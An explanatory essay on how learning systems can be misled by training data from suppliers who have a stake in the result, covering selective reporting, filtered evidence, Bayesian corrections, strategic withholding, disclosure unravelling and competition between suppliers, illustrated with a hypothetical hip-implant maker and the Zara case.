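# Training data from interested parties: when learning systems can trust it, and how its origin shapes incentives

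## What does it mean for training data to come from interested parties?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called its training data. To build a spam filter, engineers gather messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the marks. The content of the training data strongly affects what a system learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats.

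Whoever decides what goes into the training data has some control over what the trained model produces, and often has a stake in the result. For example, a manufacturer holds the safety records of its own product, and a shop manager submits the sales forecast that determines how much stock the shop will receive. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, describe such suppliers as agents who have preferences over the learning system's output. They can more plainly be called interested parties, meaning suppliers of training data who gain if the trained model produces one output rather than another.

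### How a model learns from examples

In the most common kind of machine learning, each training example has an input, x, which describes a case, and a label, y, which gives the right answer for it. If the task is to predict whether a hip implant will fail, the input might describe the patient and the device, and the label would record whether the implant failed. The outcome is the fact that the label is meant to record.

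Training also needs a way to score mistakes. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) gives the penalty for predicting f(x) when the answer was y. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, name the two popular choices, the squared loss (f(x) − y)² and the absolute loss |f(x) − y|. Averaging the penalty over a training set S gives the empirical risk of the function f:

R̂(f, S) = (1/|S|) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over all examples (x, y) in S.

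Empirical risk minimisation means picking, from some class of candidate functions, the one with the lowest empirical risk. A very simple case shows what this does. Suppose the model must give the same number for every patient, and the records code a failure as 1 and an intact implant as 0. Under the squared loss, the best number is the average of the labels, which is just the failure rate in the records. (Under the absolute loss it is the median, as Balkanski and Zhu note, and the median is 0 whenever fewer than half the implants fail. So the choice of loss can matter a lot even when everyone is honest.)

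A low empirical risk describes only old records, but a surgeon wants to know about the next patient. Applying the old results to new patients relies on the assumption that the training examples are independent random draws from the same population of cases that the model will meet in use. Statisticians call such examples "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If the assumption holds, the failure rate in the records is an unbiased estimate of the future failure rate, and more records make the estimate more precise.

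Empirical risk minimisation does not check this assumption, and it returns a number even when the sample is hand-picked. Dekel and colleagues say that truthful reporting is essential for any of the usual guarantees of learning theory, because the learning problem itself can become ill-defined if all suppliers misreport at once.

### The implant maker

In a hypothetical case, a company that makes a hip implant holds 1,000 follow-up records, of which 100 report a failure. It withholds 91 of the failures and sends on the remaining 909 records, all of them true. Only 9 of those records report a failure, so the simple model above learns a failure rate of about 1% instead of the real 10%.

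Suppose an implant fails in a patient, and a clinic reports the failure to the implant's maker. The maker is the supplier of the data. It passes records to a hospital group, the collector, which gathers the data and trains a model on it. The training procedure and the resulting model, together called the learner, turn the records into an estimate. Surgeons consult the estimate when they choose a device, and their orders go back to the maker, which gives the maker a motive to influence the estimate.

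The maker can skew the data only because it knows the outcomes, chooses which records to hand over, and gains from a model that predicts few failures. If it dropped 91 records without knowing their outcomes, it would remove about nine failures on average, and the failure rate among the other 909 would stay at about 10%. If the clinics sent every record straight to the hospital group, the maker could not withhold any. If the maker had nothing to gain, it would have no reason to separate the failures from the other records.

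The temptation to alter data is weaker when altering it costs more. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of work on people who adapt their data to an algorithm, defines such a person's utility as the value of the model's response to the altered data minus the cost of altering it. For the implant maker, the value is a larger market, and the cost is close to zero unless somebody compares its files with those of the clinics.

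### What a supplier can do

Withholding is only one of four options. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, a 2025 paper on attacks through training data, lists it as "training data reduction" and gives the example of a joint project to build a legal model, in which one participant holds back every document about a particular statute. According to the paper, the resulting model typically knows less about that area, and perhaps answers "I don't know" more often, rather than behaving incorrectly. That seems right for the legal case, where a whole subject is missing, but wrong for the implants, where the maker withholds records according to their outcome. The 909 records still cover the device well, so the model gives a confident answer that is out by a factor of ten.

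The second option is fabrication, which means supplying records that misstate what happened. The maker could reach its 1% failure rate by relabeling 90 of its 100 failures as successes, or by inventing records of 9,000 intact implants. Hiding 91 true failure records would lower the rate by about as much, and no one who checked the records the maker did send would find a false one.

A supplier can also act earlier, by choosing what gets measured. Suppose the implant tends to wear out in its sixth year. A maker that follows patients for only two years can hand over complete and accurate records that show almost no problems. Or it can define failure as surgery to remove the device, so that a painful implant still in place counts as a success. Correct labels don't always protect the learner. Shao (2024), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Social and Adversarial Data Sources*, studies an attacker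 who adds only correctly labelled points to a training set and still causes the learner to make mistakes on cases the attacker has chosen.

Finally, the supplier can change the events that the data records, which makes it harder to say what counts as misconduct. Podimata separates gaming from improvement. Someone who opens extra credit accounts before applying for a loan may raise their credit score without becoming more likely to repay, while a student who studies more to pass an admission threshold becomes a better candidate. Some features of a person are causal, meaning that changing them changes the true answer, and others are only proxies for it. An implant maker who builds a better implant lowers the failure rate in the data by lowering it in the world, and nobody should want to stop that. But suppose the maker steers its device towards young, light patients during the follow-up study.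 Failures do become rarer and each record is true, but the model is still wrong about the older and heavier patients who get the implant later.

### What a supplier may want

Suppliers also differ in what they want. Many want a favourable prediction about themselves, like Podimata's loan applicants. Others, like the implant maker, want the model to reach a general conclusion. Dekel and colleagues give another example of this second kind, from web search. Search companies hire people to score how well a page answers a query, and train their ranking function on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might give the car maker's site an unfairly low score to help pages about the big cat, and a car enthusiast might do the opposite. Neither gains anything personally, but both have views about what a good search engine should show.

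Some suppliers care only about being paid. A rater who earns a fixed sum per label does best by clicking through as fast as possible, and doesn't care what the model ends up predicting. Such a rater is not strictly an interested party, because the third condition fails. But the rater's pay still doesn't depend on whether the labels are accurate, and a collector who buys data has to deal with suppliers like this as well as with interested parties.

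Some suppliers want to damage the model. Placing data in a training set to change the model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Sabotage is its crudest use, but a supplier who wants a particular conclusion can also use it. The remedy depends partly on the motive. Dekel and colleagues contrast their work with earlier research on learning from random or malicious errors, which tried to build algorithms that tolerate bad data. They wanted algorithms that give suppliers no reason to send bad data, but this can work only on suppliers who want something that depends on the algorithm's output.

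### Store managers at Zara

The standard real example in this literature is the Spanish fashion chain Zara. According to Dekel and colleagues, the company's central warehouses used regression to predict each week's demand from past sales and store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended largely on sales in their own stores. A manager who asked for more than the store needed might get more of a popular article, so managers had a reason to exaggerate.

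*Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) gives a slightly different, first-hand account. Caro and Gallien worked with Zara on the new system and described the one it replaced. Each week, store managers received a list of available articles that didn't show the warehouse's total stock, and sent back the quantities they wanted. A warehouse team then cut the requests to fit the stock. Caro and Gallien believed that managers often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected that a best-seller would run short. MIT News reported that stores could order without limit, and that clothes piled up unsold in some places while others ran out.

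The over-ordering belongs to the manual process, before any forecast had learned from the requests. It was also believed rather than measured. Balkanski and Zhu, retelling the case much later, write that "there is evidence" of the manipulation, which is more than Caro and Gallien claimed. Nobody could go back and check the requests behind the trial of the new system, because they had not been saved. The incentive carried over to the new system because its forecast used the managers' latest requests as an input, along with past sales and the stock in each store.

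The forecast was still useful. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process*, a later article on the project, estimates from a controlled field experiment that the new process raised sales by 3–4%. The experiment compared the whole process with the old one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inflated requests, if they had any. Zara also had an easier problem than the hospital group in the implant example, which may never see the 91 missing patients. A manager's request is a guess about next week, and a week later the company can compare it with what the store sold, although sales understate what customers wanted if the shelf was empty.

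### Bias by accident

Training data can mislead even when nobody intends it to. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes systematic bias from unrepresentative or narrow sources. In its example, the users of a child welfare system need to know whether its mix of state databases, court records and social workers' notes contains too many cases of one type. The paper proposes openness about the sources, so that the people in charge can get more representative data.

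More data from the same interested supplier would not help if its reporting policy, the rule by which it decides which records to hand over, stayed the same. If the implant maker had 100,000 records and sorted them in the same way, the model would still learn 1%, only with more apparent precision. An interested supplier can also respond to countermeasures. Repairing a database fixes an accidental fault, but a maker that can no longer withhold records may try to influence what gets measured instead.

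Deliberate and accidental omissions can look identical from outside. If patients with a failed implant tend to go to a different hospital for the repair, and the first clinic loses track of them, failures drop out of the records just as they did when the maker removed them, with the same effect on the calculated failure rate. Government guidance on data security from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (as conditions change, old data gradually stops matching them) as separate risks. The implant maker fits best under the supply chain, because it hasn't modified any records.

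### Provenance

To tell these cases apart, a collector has to know where the data came from. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Here, provenance means the record of who produced a piece of data, when, and by what process, explicitly including what larger set it was chosen from.

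The larger set matters because the same records can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how they were chosen from it. Suppose a collector wants to know whether an implant fails 1% of the time or 10% of the time, and sees 100 records of intact implants. If the records are random draws from a very large number of patients, the probability that all 100 are intact is about 37% with a 1% failure rate and less than 0.003% with a 10% rate. The records then favour the 1% rate by more than ten thousand to one. Now suppose the maker picked the 100 records out of its 1,000. If 100 of those implants failed, the maker still has 900 successes to choose from and can produce the same 100 records. They fit both rates equally well, so the collector has learned almost nothing about the failure rate.

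The rule used to select the records isn't written in them, so reading them more closely can't recover it. That information has to come from another source, and outsiders seldom get it for the largest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies usually limit what they share about how they acquire and process their training data, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property.

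## How can a supplier mislead a learner with true data alone?

When the implant maker picks 100 successes out of 1,000 records, it supplies filtered evidence, meaning true data that somebody has chosen for what it shows. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence*, a topic page on a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, warns that such evidence can be highly misleading but can still be useful to people who handle it with care. How useful it is depends on what the recipient knows about how the data was chosen, as an exact calculation with a coin can show.

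### Three heads out of ten

The puzzle comes from *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), and *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) works through the numbers. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

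Suppose the reporter had decided before the first flip to report those three flips, whatever they showed. Each head is twice as likely from the heads-biased coin, so the odds in its favour are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. Suppose instead that the rule was to report every head and no tails. The other seven flips must then have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

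The answer changes if the reporter selects flips differently. A reporter who wants the coin to look heads-biased might report three heads picked at random from all the heads in the ten flips. The report then proves only that there were at least three heads. That happens 99.7% of the time with the heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with the other coin, so the odds are about 1.4 to 1 in favor of the heads-biased coin.

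One formula covers all these cases. Write θ for a hypothesis about the world, r for the report, D for a full data set that the supplier might hold, and π(r | D) for the chance that the supplier's reporting policy turns D into r. Then

P(r | θ) = Σ P(D | θ) · π(r | D), summed over every possible D.

P(D | θ) describes how the world produces the data, and π(r | D) describes how the supplier chooses what to report. Suppose a coin with probability p of heads is flipped ten times, and the report lists three flips, all heads. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, 128 data sets lead to this report, one for each way the other seven flips could fall, and their probabilities add up to p³. If the reporter mentions every head and only heads, the other seven flips must be tails, so only one data set leads to the report, with probability p³(1 − p)⁷.

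A listener who is unsure of the reporter's policy can average over the possible policies. Suppose the reporter is equally likely to follow a policy of reporting every head or one of reporting three flips chosen in advance, with every set of three equally likely. The same report then gives odds of about 1.05 to 1, so uncertainty about the policy can remove nearly everything the listener might have learned from the report.

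Being wrong about the reporter's policy is worse than being unsure of it. Davis points out that selective reporting never misleads a listener who knows the policy, while one who mistakes a biased reporter for an impartial one can be led to believe almost anything. For example, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still land tails about 100 times in ten thousand flips. A reporter can truthfully list only those tails to someone who takes them for a fair sample.

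Even the reason a report ends can affect how much a listener should believe its conclusion. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky discussed a clever arguer whose job is to persuade people that a diamond is in box B. The listener's belief that it is there should start at one half, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop suddenly when he concludes, because he has then run out of points. Another commenter added that if lightning killed the arguer just after he began, the listener's belief should stay very close to one half.

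### What training leaves out

Ordinary training uses P(D | θ) and ignores π(r | D). A model that outputs probabilities is commonly trained to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. This is the same as finding the θ that makes the supplied records most probable, as if they were all the data there was. For the three reported heads, that means maximising p × p × p, so the best fit is a coin that always lands heads. The answer is the same whether the reporter chose which three flips to report in advance or picked out three heads afterwards.

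More data doesn't fix this. Let P(x, y) be the true distribution of inputs and labels, and suppose the supplier hands over a record with input x and label y with probability s(x, y). The supplied records then follow a different distribution,

Q(x, y) = P(x, y) · s(x, y) / S,

where S is the overall share of records that the supplier hands over. As the records pile up, the empirical risk settles on the average loss under Q, and empirical risk minimisation settles on the best predictor for Q. For a yes-or-no label, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities and a flexible enough model, this gives

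learned odds of y = 1 = true odds × s(x, 1) / s(x, 0).

If an implant maker reports all of its successes but only 9% of its failures, a learner will estimate the odds of failure as 1 to 100 when they are actually 1 to 9. More records reported at the same rates won't correct the error, because its size depends on those rates and not on the number of records.

The expression also shows when selection is harmless. If the maker sends few records about elderly patients but picks them without regard to outcome, s(x, 1) and s(x, 0) are equal and cancel, so the estimate for the elderly is noisier but not skewed. The terms cancel only if x includes whatever the maker selects on. If the maker sends mainly records of lighter patients, and weight affects failure but isn't in the records, the estimate is skewed again.

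A collector who knew s could correct the distortion by weighting each record by 1/s. Each reported implant failure would then count as about eleven, and the estimated failure rate would return to 10%. This correction is standard in survey statistics, but it requires a value for s, which the supplied records don't contain. It also fails if the maker withholds every failure, because there are no failure records to reweight.

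Selection of this kind can bias results even when the samples are very large and all the data are true. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites Hunt Allcott's study of 111 randomised trials of a home energy-saving programme, which covered more than 8 million Americans. The company behind it ran the early trials at sites where the programme worked unusually well. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a laboratory study also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, describe Allcott's finding that results from the first ten sites significantly overstated the average effect at the next 101.

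Adding suppliers helps if they filter differently, because one supplier's habits then stand out against the others'. Davis is more worried about a filter that everyone shares. In his toy model, a third of facts suit a Blue party, a third a Green party and a third neither, and residents of a Green city get into trouble if they report more than one blue fact for every three green ones. Suppose nine facts bear on a decision, three of each kind, and honest residents report as much as they safely can. All three blue facts still reach the public, but people mention each a third as often as any other fact.

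Davis scores the discussion with an entropy measure, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly, and finds only a modest loss, from a maximum of 3.17 to 3.03. He chose the measure to keep the arithmetic easy, and it makes the filter's effect look rather small. A learner that estimated the share of blue facts by counting mentions would get one-seventh instead of one-third, and hearing from more residents of the same city would not change that estimate. As a partial remedy, Davis proposes that people be open about how they filter, so that listeners can correct for it.

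### Can a learner model the supplier as well?

The formula suggests a cure, which is to give the learner a model of the supplier's reporting policy along with its model of the world. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that nothing computable can do this in full generality. He labelled the claim a theorem or conjecture, and offered a proof sketch. It concerns a Bayesian listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another, and who cannot have all of these properties at once:

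- **A rich hypothesis space.** The listener gives some probability to the speaker's listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** The speaker may leave things out, but once it has claimed X, the listener is certain of X.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program could calculate the listener's probability for any statement.

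The proof sketch uses a speaker who recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list these theorems, so the listener starts out giving some probability to the speaker doing the same. After enough theorems, that probability can pass one half. The listener then thinks it more likely than not that the speaker will eventually recite every theorem. It also believes whatever the speaker claims, so it must already give every theorem a probability above one half, including those it hasn't heard. By minimal consistency, it gives every statement that the axioms refute a probability below one half. A program that calculated these beliefs could therefore separate provable statements from refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do that for arithmetic.

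The argument still works when the listener's trust in the speaker is imperfect. If the listener gives each of the speaker's claims a 99% chance of being true, and becomes 90% confident that the speaker is working through the theorems, it must still give every theorem a probability of at least 0.89. The argument fails only if the listener gives claims no better than even odds of being true, and a listener with so little trust learns little from anybody.

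The speaker in the proof isn't misleading anyone, since it tells the truth and eventually states every theorem. The listener can predict its next statement by running the same program, but it is hard to turn predictions about what the speaker will claim into consistent beliefs about whether the claims are true.

Demski's argument implies that real learners can't be perfect, but it doesn't estimate how large their errors will be or rule out corrections that work well enough in practice. A model that only predicts records avoids the problem by doing just the easier part of the task. It learns what suppliers tend to report, which may differ from what happened. A statistician who corrects for selection instead gives up the rich hypothesis space and considers a short list of simple supplier policies, as in the coin example. This makes the calculation easy, but a supplier whose policy isn't on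 the list can still fool the statistician.

### When selected data beats random data

Selected data can still be informative if the recipient knows the filter. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes a case in which a data point below the expected average should raise the estimate of the average. Suppose a critic of a product has 100 measurements of its quality, each equal to the true average plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes the worst one. The worst of 100 such measurements usually lies about 2.5 below the true average. If a reader expected an average of 0 and knows that the critic's published figure of −1 is the worst of 100, they should conclude that the true average is probably nearer 1.5.

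In *Strategic Sample Selection* (*Econometrica*, 2021), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen compared the best results from a larger pool with the same number of results taken at random. They found that either set can be more informative, depending on how the noise is distributed.

When measurement noise is normal, an evaluator can learn more from the best of ten measurements than from one chosen at random, provided they know how it was selected. The best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, so the evaluator can subtract that amount. The resulting estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.59, against 1 for a single random measurement, because high values of a normal variable are rare enough that the maximum differs little from one set of ten to the next.

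Selection has the opposite effect when the noise is exponential, which has a heavier upper tail. The larger of two such measurements has the same distribution as one random measurement with further independent noise added, so it is worse than a single random measurement. With Gumbel noise, whose shape is in between, selection moves the result upward by a known amount and changes nothing else.

More generally, when each measurement is the truth plus noise, the effect of selection depends on the noise's reverse hazard rate, which is its probability density divided by its cumulative probability. Selection always helps if the logarithm of this rate is concave (its graph bends downward) and always hurts if the logarithm is convex.

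Handing over all ten measurements would still be better than supplying just one, whether selected or random, because the average of all ten has a standard deviation of 0.32. A selected measurement is better than a random one only if the evaluator correctly anticipates the selection. An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten for a random draw overestimates by 1.54 standard deviations. One who knows about the selection but thinks the pool held ten measurements when it held 100 subtracts 1.54 instead of 2.51, and still overestimates by almost one standard deviation.

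The 2017 paper has a smaller model of the same situation, in which a researcher wants an evaluator to approve a treatment. Degan and colleagues simplified it further for their laboratory experiment. There are two sites of equal size, and at each the treatment is equally likely to work (an effect of 1) or not (an effect of 0). The researcher secretly learns the effect at one site, then runs a trial at one of the two. He naturally uses the site he knows about if the treatment works there, and the other site if it doesn't. The evaluator sees the result but not how he chose the site. She approves if she expects the average effect over both sites to be at least k, her cost of approving.

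When the site is chosen at random, successes happen half the time, and she expects an average effect of 3/4 after a success and 1/4 after a failure. When the researcher selects the site, successes happen three-quarters of the time, and she should expect only 2/3 after seeing one. After a failure, she can conclude that the treatment works at neither site, because the researcher would have used a working site if he had known of one.

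This selection helps an evaluator who is easy to persuade. If k is 0.1, she approves after either result of a random trial, so the trial is useless to her, but she correctly withholds approval after a failure in a selected trial. If k is 0.7, selection hurts both sides, because she would approve after a success at a random site but never approves when the site is selected. The researcher would like to promise not to look in advance, but if she believed him, he would gain by looking.

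The kind of selection matters too. Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a researcher who knows how healthy one patient would be without the treatment, and treats that patient only if they would be healthy anyway. In their model, a patient reaches the top score only if they were already healthy and the treatment works. A top score is therefore as convincing as in an honest trial, and it occurs more often (3/8 of the time instead of 1/4, in their symmetric example), so a demanding evaluator who expects this selection benefits from it.

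Evidence from real trials is less reassuring. The same paper cites research by Kenneth Schulz and colleagues, who found that when trials poorly concealed which treatment each patient would get, they reported effects about 40% larger than properly randomised trials did. Some investigators had held sealed envelopes up to the light to see the assignments inside. A reader who didn't know which trials had poor concealment couldn't make the right correction.

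### Do people allow for selection?

Degan and colleagues tested the two-site game on volunteers in Montreal. Each site was a bin of 50 balls, all red or all blue, and each red ball was worth one point. One player chose a bin, the computer showed its colour to both players, and the other player, the evaluator, decided whether to accept the whole project or keep a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. In the first 30 rounds, the chooser knew neither bin's colour in advance. In the next 30, the chooser privately learned the colour of one bin before choosing. Three sessions matched 18 pairs of people. In a fourth, 18 evaluators played with a computer that took the chooser's role and always selected in its own favour.

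The human researchers played much as theory predicts. They followed the self-serving strategy 84% of the time, and a third of them followed it in every round.

The table compares what the evaluators did in the second 30 rounds with what theory predicts for someone who allows for the selection and for someone who ignores it.

| Sure payment and colour shown | Accepts if she allows for selection | Accepts if she ignores selection | Accepted, human researcher | Accepted, computer researcher |
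|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, red | Always | Always | 92% | 97% |
| 10 points, blue | Never | Always | 43% | 37% |
| 40 points, red | Always | Always | 90% | 99% |
| 40 points, blue | Never | Never | 13% | 16% |
| 70 points, red | Never | Always | 46% | 46% |
| 70 points, blue | Never | Never | 9% | 2% |

The predictions differ in only two rows, and in those rows the evaluators' behavior fell between them. That alone doesn't prove that the evaluators overlooked the selection, because they were also erratic without it. When 70 points were at stake and the researcher had blindly chosen a red bin, they should always have accepted, but those facing humans accepted only 51% of the time.

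The change between the two halves of the session is more informative. Against human researchers, acceptance in the two decisive rows fell from 60% to 43% and from 51% to 46%, but neither drop was statistically significant. Against the computer, it fell from 88% to 37% and from 65% to 46%, both significant drops. People seem to discount selected evidence better when they can be sure how the selector behaves. I consider this tentative, because most direct comparisons between the human and computer sessions found no significant difference, and the selection rounds always came second, when everyone had more practice.

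Researchers usually benefited from selection. Degan and colleagues calculated expected earnings from how often people made each choice, to remove the effect of chance. Researchers earned more with private information when the sure payment was 40 points (64.5 against 59.0) or 70 points (33.7 against 29.2), although theory predicted a loss at 70. According to the paper's summary, researchers always benefit, but its figures show no gain at 10 points (75.5 against 75.9). Evaluators did slightly better under selection at 10 and 40 points and slightly worse at 70, as theory predicted. At 70 points they averaged 68.4, so they would have earned more by keeping the sure payment every time.

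### Withholding part of a record

A supplier can also hand over every record but leave something out of each. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li, Rein and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants for credit or university places who can hide some of their features, such as a bad test score, from the classifier that judges them. These applicants withhold data when the model is in use, and what they hide depends on the model, because its rule gives them the motive to hide it.

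Suppose a university fills in any missing score with the average, a common way to handle gaps. This does little harm while scores go missing by accident. But once applicants know the rule, everyone with a below-average score leaves it blank. The classifier may have been accurate on the old records, but a blank now suggests a below-average score.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues look for classifiers that give applicants no reason to hide anything, because revealing another feature can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. They offer three methods. Min-Cut gives the most accurate classifier of this kind when the designer knows the true distribution of the data, but it can produce complicated rules that overfit a small sample. Hill-Climbing combines several simpler classifiers, each using its own set of features, and accepts an applicant if any of them does. The third method is a version of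 logistic regression in which dropping a feature can never raise an applicant's score, which is a weighted sum of all the features. All three performed well on real data sets.

With this protection, the university can no longer treat an applicant with a low score more harshly than one who left the score blank, even if honest records would justify it. The methods also need data that shows what applicants are like before they start hiding things. A collector whose only records come from people who have already left things out lacks that data and must again guess the reporting policy.

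## When do silence or competition between suppliers reveal the truth?

A collector who doesn't know a supplier's reporting policy can sometimes work it out from what the supplier wants. A maker with good results has an incentive to publish them, so its silence suggests that the results are bad. A competitor may also publish what the maker leaves out. Economists have shown that either silence or competition can reveal the whole truth, but only under conditions that a collector has to check.

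### Ten implant makers

Suppose ten companies make hip implants. Maker 1's implants fail 1% of the time, maker 2's fail 2% of the time, and so on up to 10% for maker 10. Each maker knows its own rate and can either publish it, with proof, or say nothing. Surgeons know that the rates run from 1% to 10%, but not which rate belongs to which maker. Every maker wants surgeons to expect its implants to fail as rarely as possible.

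If all ten stay silent, surgeons expect a failure rate of 5.5% from each, the group's average. Makers 1 to 5 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. That leaves makers 6 to 10, whose average is 8%, and once surgeons expect 8% from a silent maker, makers 6 and 7 publish too. The average of the last three is 9%, so maker 8 publishes. The average of the last two is 9.5%, so maker 9 publishes. Only maker 10 is still silent, so surgeons can work out its rate.

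Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can be vague or silent, but he can't lie. Formally, he reports a set of possibilities that must include the true data x. The most precise report contains only x, and the vaguest contains every possibility.

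The proof is short. Write θ for the product's quality and r(x) for the report that the salesman makes when his data is x. He could always disclose exactly x, so he picks another report only if it makes the buyer expect at least as much:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)], for every x.

A buyer who understands the salesman's reporting policy is right on average, so the two sides of the inequality must be equal when averaged over all possible data. If a vague report overstated the product's value for some x, it would have to understate it for others, which the inequality rules out. So the two sides are equal for every x, and the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

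Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as his report allows, so if the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it probably just meets it. Milgrom added that his argument was essentially the same as one in a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman, who published his version in 1981.

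Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the data. The salesman can then show his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer still isn't fooled, because he knows how many results there were.

### What stops the process

In the example, surgeons can verify what makers publish, publishing is free, every maker is sure to have data, and each maker's interest is obvious. If any of these conditions fails, unravelling can stop early or never start.

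Without verification, maker 10 can claim a 1% failure rate as easily as maker 1 can. The claims then carry no information, so surgeons again expect a 5.5% failure rate from every maker.

If publishing costs money, the weaker makers may stay silent. Suppose the cost hurts a maker as much as if surgeons expected its failure rate to be just over one percentage point higher. Makers 1 to 7 still publish, in stages. Surgeons then expect a 9% failure rate from the three silent makers. Publishing would lower the rate they expect from maker 8 by only one point, which isn't enough to cover the cost, so maker 8 stays silent along with makers 9 and 10.

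Milgrom admitted that his third condition was extreme, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose.

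The same doubt protects makers of bad implants. Suppose each maker has a one-in-ten chance of having no follow-up data, whatever its failure rate, and surgeons can't tell which makers these are. If makers 9 and 10 hide their results and the others publish whenever they can, then on average one maker is silent for lack of data, with an expected failure rate of 5.5%, and another 1.8 are hiding rates that average 9.5%. Surgeons would therefore expect a failure rate of about 8.1% from a silent maker, so maker 8 prefers to publish, while makers 9 and 10 do better by staying silent. If half of all makers lacked data, makers 7 to 10 would hide their results, and surgeons would expect only about 6.4% from a silent maker.

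Surgeons who know these odds are still right on average. But they are as suspicious of a maker that has no data as of one that is hiding something.

The last condition is that surgeons know which way a maker wants to sway them. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) gives the example of a politician deciding whether to disclose past tax returns. Voters might like to see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, which would excuse the low taxes he is known to have paid. According to the post, not knowing which they prefer isn't enough on its own to keep him quiet, but a cautious politician may prefer silence to a gamble. Collectors face a related problem when they don't know what a supplier wants. If a search rater skips the query "Jaguar" and the search company doesn't know whether the rater prefers cats or cars, it can't tell which meaning the missing score would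 have favored.

### How people read silence

Even when all four conditions hold, unravelling requires an audience that assumes the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. In theory, receivers treat silence as the worst possible news, so senders gain nothing from it.

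Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct. So senders probably understood the game. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders had noticed this. This fits the Montreal experiment with red and blue bins, in which evaluators seemed to allow only partly for how a researcher had chosen a site.

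A moderate lack of scepticism can protect several bad suppliers. If surgeons always expected a 7.5% failure rate from a silent maker, makers 8, 9 and 10 would stay silent, and their implants would fail 9% of the time on average. Surgeons who follow their own patients would eventually notice the difference, but a model trained once on the makers' figures would not correct for it, because it receives no data on later outcomes.

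### Suppliers with opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision-maker who receives verifiable information from suppliers may not need competition if he is strategically sophisticated and well informed about which facts matter and what the supplier wants. The surgeons in the ten-maker example are decision-makers of this kind, and they learn each maker's failure rate from that maker alone.

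Competition isn't generally enough for a judge who lacks this sophistication or knowledge. Suppose two makers both want surgeons to trust a new type of implant, and each submits only its successes. A judge who takes the records at face value will have twice as many of them but will still overestimate how well the implant works.

When suppliers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge may need less sophistication and prior knowledge, or even none. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition: whatever the truth is, at least one supplier must want it known. The suppliers then reveal everything relevant in equilibrium.

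Suppose an implant maker and a rival hold the same 1,000 follow-up records, 100 of which report failures. The maker hands over the 900 successes and the rival hands over the 100 failures. A hospital group that merges the two files and removes any duplicates gets the true failure rate of 10% without considering either supplier's motives.

The hospital group still has to merge the files sensibly. If it trained on equal numbers of records from each side to be fair, its model would learn a failure rate of 50%. The rival also needs access to the data. If the rival had only a random fifth of the records, it could supply about 20 failures, and the merged file would show a failure rate of about 2.2%.

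Access is central to Gentzkow and Kamenica's own example, in which two companies sell competing drugs. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of all consumers buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if they think it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let consumers find out whether its own drug works for them, or reveal nothing.

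If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one reveals information, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because most consumers learn that that company's drug isn't right for them and many buy the other one. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Both would therefore gain from agreeing to inform consumers, but when they compete, each does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does.

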